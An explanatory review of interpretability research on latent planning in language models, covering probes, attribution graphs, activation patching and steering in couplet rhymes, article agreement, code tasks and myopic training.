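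To reconstruct the map, the first probes took an activation and a pair of coordinates and predicted whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, or lay beyond the edge of a smaller grid. A small neural network was right for about 70% of cells and a linear probe for 39%. The decoded maps were blurred, with the agent and goal spread over several neighbouring cells. Accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

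Depending on the number of walls, 37 to 88% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. The model may have been choosing moves that fit an inaccurate internal map. But a wrong move can also be right on a blurred map by chance, and the researchers did not measure how often this would happen with random wrong moves.

To look for plans, they trained a four-layer transformer to predict the model's next ten moves. The transformer predicted all ten at once, so that it could not base one prediction on an earlier one. The table shows how often all its predictions up to a given move were correct.

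| Moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| First four moves | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| First five moves | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model represents a longer plan before it reasons and mainly the next move afterwards. The results are compatible with this, but random guessing is too weak a baseline. If the agent repeats its previous direction 60% of the time, a decoder that gets the first move right 40% of the time can simply predict the same direction for the next three. It would get all four moves right about 9% of the time (0.4 × 0.6³) without any information about moves after the first. It could do better still by using the goal's position, which the activations roughly encode.

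The drop after reasoning is also hard to interpret. If the model has written out a route, later computation can retrieve it from the text, so the last few tokens don't need to contain it. The decoder may also be missing a lot, since it predicted the first move correctly only 54% of the time even just before the model answered.

The researchers did not edit the maps or the plans, and they leave causal tests to future work. Unlike the Sokoban experiments, their results therefore do not rule out that the decoder predicts moves from the position. A comparable test would use a grid with two equally short routes around a wall, change the decoded route before the model starts to move, and check whether the model then follows the other route.

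## Plans in language models

In the grid world, GPT-OSS reasoned in writing before each move, so it could keep a plan in the text. A language model might also plan without writing the plan down. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", it has to write "an" before the noun. To choose the right article reliably, it needs some information about the noun in advance.

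### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for a latent plan. First, the model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning). Second, the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that prepare for the later one (backward planning). For example, a representation of "accountant" would have to cause the model to write both "accountant" and the "an" before it.

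A probe could predict the future numbers of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting requires no plan. Meeting only the first condition is not enough for a plan either. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing this representation might stop it from writing "Austin", but the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

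Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar definition into a test for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a model will write "sort" a few tokens from now. A feature counts as planning for "sort" if it passes two checks:

- Future-token encoding: the researchers multiply the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, and "sort" is among the highest scores.
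- Precursor influence: they subtract the feature's direction from an earlier activation and let the model continue. The next token changes, at least one token between it and "sort" changes, and "sort" no longer appears.

If a feature passes the first check but matters only just before the model writes "sort", it counts as improvisation.

The researchers applied the test to Gemma 2 2B on 60 short Python tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. The test found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the rest. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After "sorted(marks", it wrote a comma and then code to sort by the element at index 1. Features for "1" were already active when the model was choosing the comma, although "1" came eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed these features,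 the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote "1".

However, the three parts of the second check are not independent. Once the model has closed the bracket, it has no place left for "1", so a feature that only favoured the comma could pass if "1" happened to be among its highest-scoring tokens. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features passed with only one relevant token in their top ten.

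Another example shows that the test can report a plan at a point before one could exist. The model wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers that includes n + 2, and the test traced the plan for "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt. From its position, this seems to be the "find" in "Write a function to find", which comes before the words that specify what to find. An activation there cannot contain a plan for this formula.

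Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign features made it write the correct formula. This correction is better evidence than the loss of a word, since damage to the activations would be unlikely to correct a formula.

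### Choosing a rhyme before the line begins

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen "rabbit" before starting the line.

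To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They first trained a second network to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers with 30 million features that people can often label. An arrow in the graph means that one feature directly affects another. For "rabbit", the graph suggested the following steps:

1. The end of the first line activates features for words that rhyme with "it".
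2. At the line break, these activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. As Claude writes the second line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help produce "like".
4. At the end of the line, they help produce "rabbit" itself.

The graph describes the imitation, which does not reproduce Claude's activations perfectly. The graph also takes the attention patterns from Claude's run as given, so it cannot explain why a token attends to one position rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.

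They therefore tested the graph by editing Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the second line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line dropped the comparison as well as the word "rabbit", so the features affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In another experiment, they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. They tried this edit at different tokens, and it changed the last word only at the line break.

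They also added "green" or "rabbit" to 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, Claude normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both cases the whole line leads up to the added word, even though that word doesn't rhyme. But the 70% includes every line that ended with the added word, and some of those lines did little to lead up to it, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

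Together, the edits meet both conditions for a plan, at least in some poems. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude does not always plan or because their imitation of Claude misses some features. When Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", Nainani and colleagues found no feature that passed both of their checks, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word.

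### Decoding a rhyme without finding a plan

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether other models also store the coming rhyme at the line break, and whether they use it there. The study covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment used ordinary text as a negative control. Models continued 1,200 passages, and linear probes predicted tokens at several distances ahead. The probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency.

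The researchers then had the models complete 1,200 couplets and trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. On average, this word came eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break did far better than probes that predicted eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. In the largest models, they also did better than probes at the first few words of the second line, although those words are closer to the rhyme.

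The control shows that activations do not generally reveal a word eight tokens away, but it does not show that the model has chosen a word at the line break, because a couplet is more predictable than ordinary text. If the first line ends in "fright", the second will probably end in a word such as "night" or "light". The probe would also score highly if the activations at the line break merely copied the sound of "fright". Ma and Rui raise this possibility and add that the model may never use this copy at later tokens.

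To test whether they do, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fear", copied the activation at one token into a run where the line ended in "fright" instead, and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". One successful edit produced "and hoped that someone would appear". They used five pairs of lines and 20 completions for each. The table shows results for eight of the models when the researchers patched every layer at once. The second column compares probes at the line break with probes at the first token of the new line.

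| Model | Is the rhyme easier to decode at the line break? | New rhyme after patching the first line's last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | No clear difference | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | No clear difference | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Yes | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | No clear difference | 79% | 0% |
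| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |

The rhyme is easier to decode at the line break in every Gemma model and in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but only Gemma 3 27B uses that information. The others continue to rely on the last word of the first line. With only the probe results, a researcher would probably have concluded that Llama 3 70B has a plan at the line break, but the patching shows that it does not.

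In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Patching the last word works in early layers and stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Patching the line break at the best single layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time, although with only five pairs of lines the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78%. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, while changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

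Even in Gemma 3 27B, this is not yet a full plan. The line break may contain only the sound the next line has to end with, not a particular word. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their experiment does not test whether the stored information changes the words before it.

### Does the line prepare for its last word?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested this in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change the rhyme of the next line, they took the difference between the average activations for two rhymes, such as "-ain" and "-ick", and added 1.5 times that difference to the activations at a single token.

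This steering worked in all the models when applied at the last word of the first line, though less well in those that were bad at rhyming. When applied at the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's result. Maar and colleagues count success at the last word as evidence of forward planning, and conclude that implicit planning is universal in models of this size. But a model that improvised every word would also respond to steering at the last word. That token has to represent its own sound for the model to read the poem, so making "brick" look like a word ending in "-ain" is much like changing the prompt.

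Their other test provides better evidence. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete the remaining text. If "enduring every" had prepared for the rhyme, the model should choose an "-ick" word more often than chance, even without "brick" in the text. All 23 models completed their rhyming lines with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers steered the same couplet towards "-ain", the line ended in "enduring sun and rain". In the same test, models completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed normal lines with the original one.

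Perhaps only the last few words before the rhyme prepare for it. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme into the second line. They attend to the end of the first line at every token of the second, but they mostly affect word choice near the end of the second line. A model that worked this way could start the line without a plan and begin choosing words to fit a rhyme only a few words before it.

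### What grows with size

Hanna and Ameisen studied planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They looked at its simplest form, in which a word has to agree with the one after it. Each model had to choose "a" or "an" before a noun, "is" or "are" before a number, or "el" or "la" before a Spanish noun.

All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but "a" is also the more common article. The two smallest never wrote "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes did, and only the largest model was right in more than 80% of the cases that called for "an". On the task with numbers, the smaller models produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb, so they did not fail simply because they couldn't work out the answer.

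The researchers used attribution graphs to find features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", that were already active at "is". Removing these features made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly. Strengthening them fivefold corrected many errors, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, whereas strengthening random features did not. The smaller models therefore had part of the mechanism, but it was too weak. The edits hardly affected nouns that take "a", perhaps because a model can get these right by defaulting to "a".

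The "accountant" features affect the choice of "an" mainly through other features, including some that promote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while keeping all other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. Most of the effect therefore doesn't come from a resemblance between the directions for "accountant" and "an", which would make strengthening one automatically strengthen the other.

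The models did worse on the Spanish task. None correctly chose "la" more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few features for the upcoming noun. A model that plans in one task therefore may not plan in another, even a similar one.

In couplets, forward planning grew with model size, but backward planning remained weak. Qwen3 14B found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers steered the models by replacing the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To see whether the rest of the second line had adapted, they removed its last word and had the model choose it again with the steering still on. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the words it had written under steering.

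This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found that the earlier words in a line led up to its rhyme in every model, including the Qwen3 models. But Hanna and Ameisen left both the first line and the steering in place, and either can produce a rhyme regardless of the words in between. Their test could therefore miss a weak effect that shows up when both are removed.

The attribution graphs suggest how the Qwen models find a rhyme so late. Near the end of the second line, features for "almost at the end of a line" become active and cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from earlier in the text. Strengthening these features early in the line made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. In a few couplets, Qwen3 14B also activated a feature for a particular word slightly before the word appeared, such as one for "night" before "in the night". Activating such features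 during ordinary stories sometimes produced a whole phrase that fitted the word, and did so more often in larger models.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan backwards. During training, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else has written. Even if the model would have written "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an", so the mistake does not make the noun harder to predict. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes, but they did not test this.

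### Useful now or prepared for later

Activations can also predict later words by accident. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why an activation might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something to help with later tokens even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. For instance, knowing that a text is about cooking helps predict both the next word and the twentieth.

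Ordinary training encourages both. The total error is a sum over all the tokens the model has to predict:

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

The activation at token i directly affects ℓᵢ, the error in predicting the next token. It also affects later errors, because the model uses it when processing later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by adjusting each activation only to reduce ℓᵢ, ignoring its effect on later errors. This training does not reward pre-caching, so any advantage of ordinary training shows how much pre-caching helps.

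They first built an artificial task in which the model occasionally had to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is difficult for a small network, so it helps to calculate each one as its number arrives. The ordinary model learned to do this, and its error was below 0.1. The myopic model's error was between about 1.0 and 1.3, at best a little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

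On real text, the difference was much smaller. A small GPT-2 model reached an error of 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 when it could not read earlier tokens at all. The myopic model thus kept 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories, with errors of 2.53 for ordinary and 3.29 for myopic training. The value of pre-caching therefore depends on the text and the network as well as on size. They then examined autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they removed it at one token and calculated

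Q = change in the predictions of later tokens ÷ change in the prediction of the next token

A high Q suggests pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and checked which features it relied on. If pre-caching explained why activations predict later tokens, the map should have relied mainly on features with a high Q. Instead, it relied more on features with a low Q, which they call strong evidence for breadcrumbs over implicit planning.

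That conclusion is reasonable for the average feature in ordinary text, but it does not rule out plans of the kind Hanna and Ameisen describe. A representation of "accountant" helps the model choose "an" as the very next token, so it would count as a breadcrumb even though it is also a plan. The network that stored sines was preparing for later calculations, but it had not chosen any future output. Whether information is useful for the current prediction therefore does not determine whether it belongs to a plan.

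Editing the activations is a more direct test. Hanna and Ameisen trained probes to predict which of four animals a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. In Llama 3 8B, the probes had an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to another animal. The model introduced that other animal less than 10% of the time. This suggests that the probes had found a likely continuation rather than a choice the model had already made. But the model could still attend to the earlier tokens of the original prompt, so a choice stored there would have survived the edit.

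### From one word to several steps

None of these experiments shows a model representing two future steps and the order in which they have to happen. Claude's "rabbit" and "habit" were alternatives for the same place in the line, and the features found for Gemma's Python programs each pointed to a single token, such as "sort".

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the activations that small models compute before they produce any output, and measured how much the compressed activations revealed about each later token. In models trained on artificial grammars, they mainly revealed the first few tokens. In models trained to find paths, they also revealed a good deal about later steps. The measurement does not show whether the models use information about later steps to choose the first one.

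Showing this would require edits like those made to the Sokoban agent's route. Suppose a model is about to write directions to a museum across a river, which can be crossed by a bridge or a tunnel. If the model has planned the route, changing its representation of the crossing from the bridge to the tunnel should also change the first turn, while the directions still end at the museum. If the edit changes only the word "bridge" to "tunnel", the model may have represented a future word but not a route.
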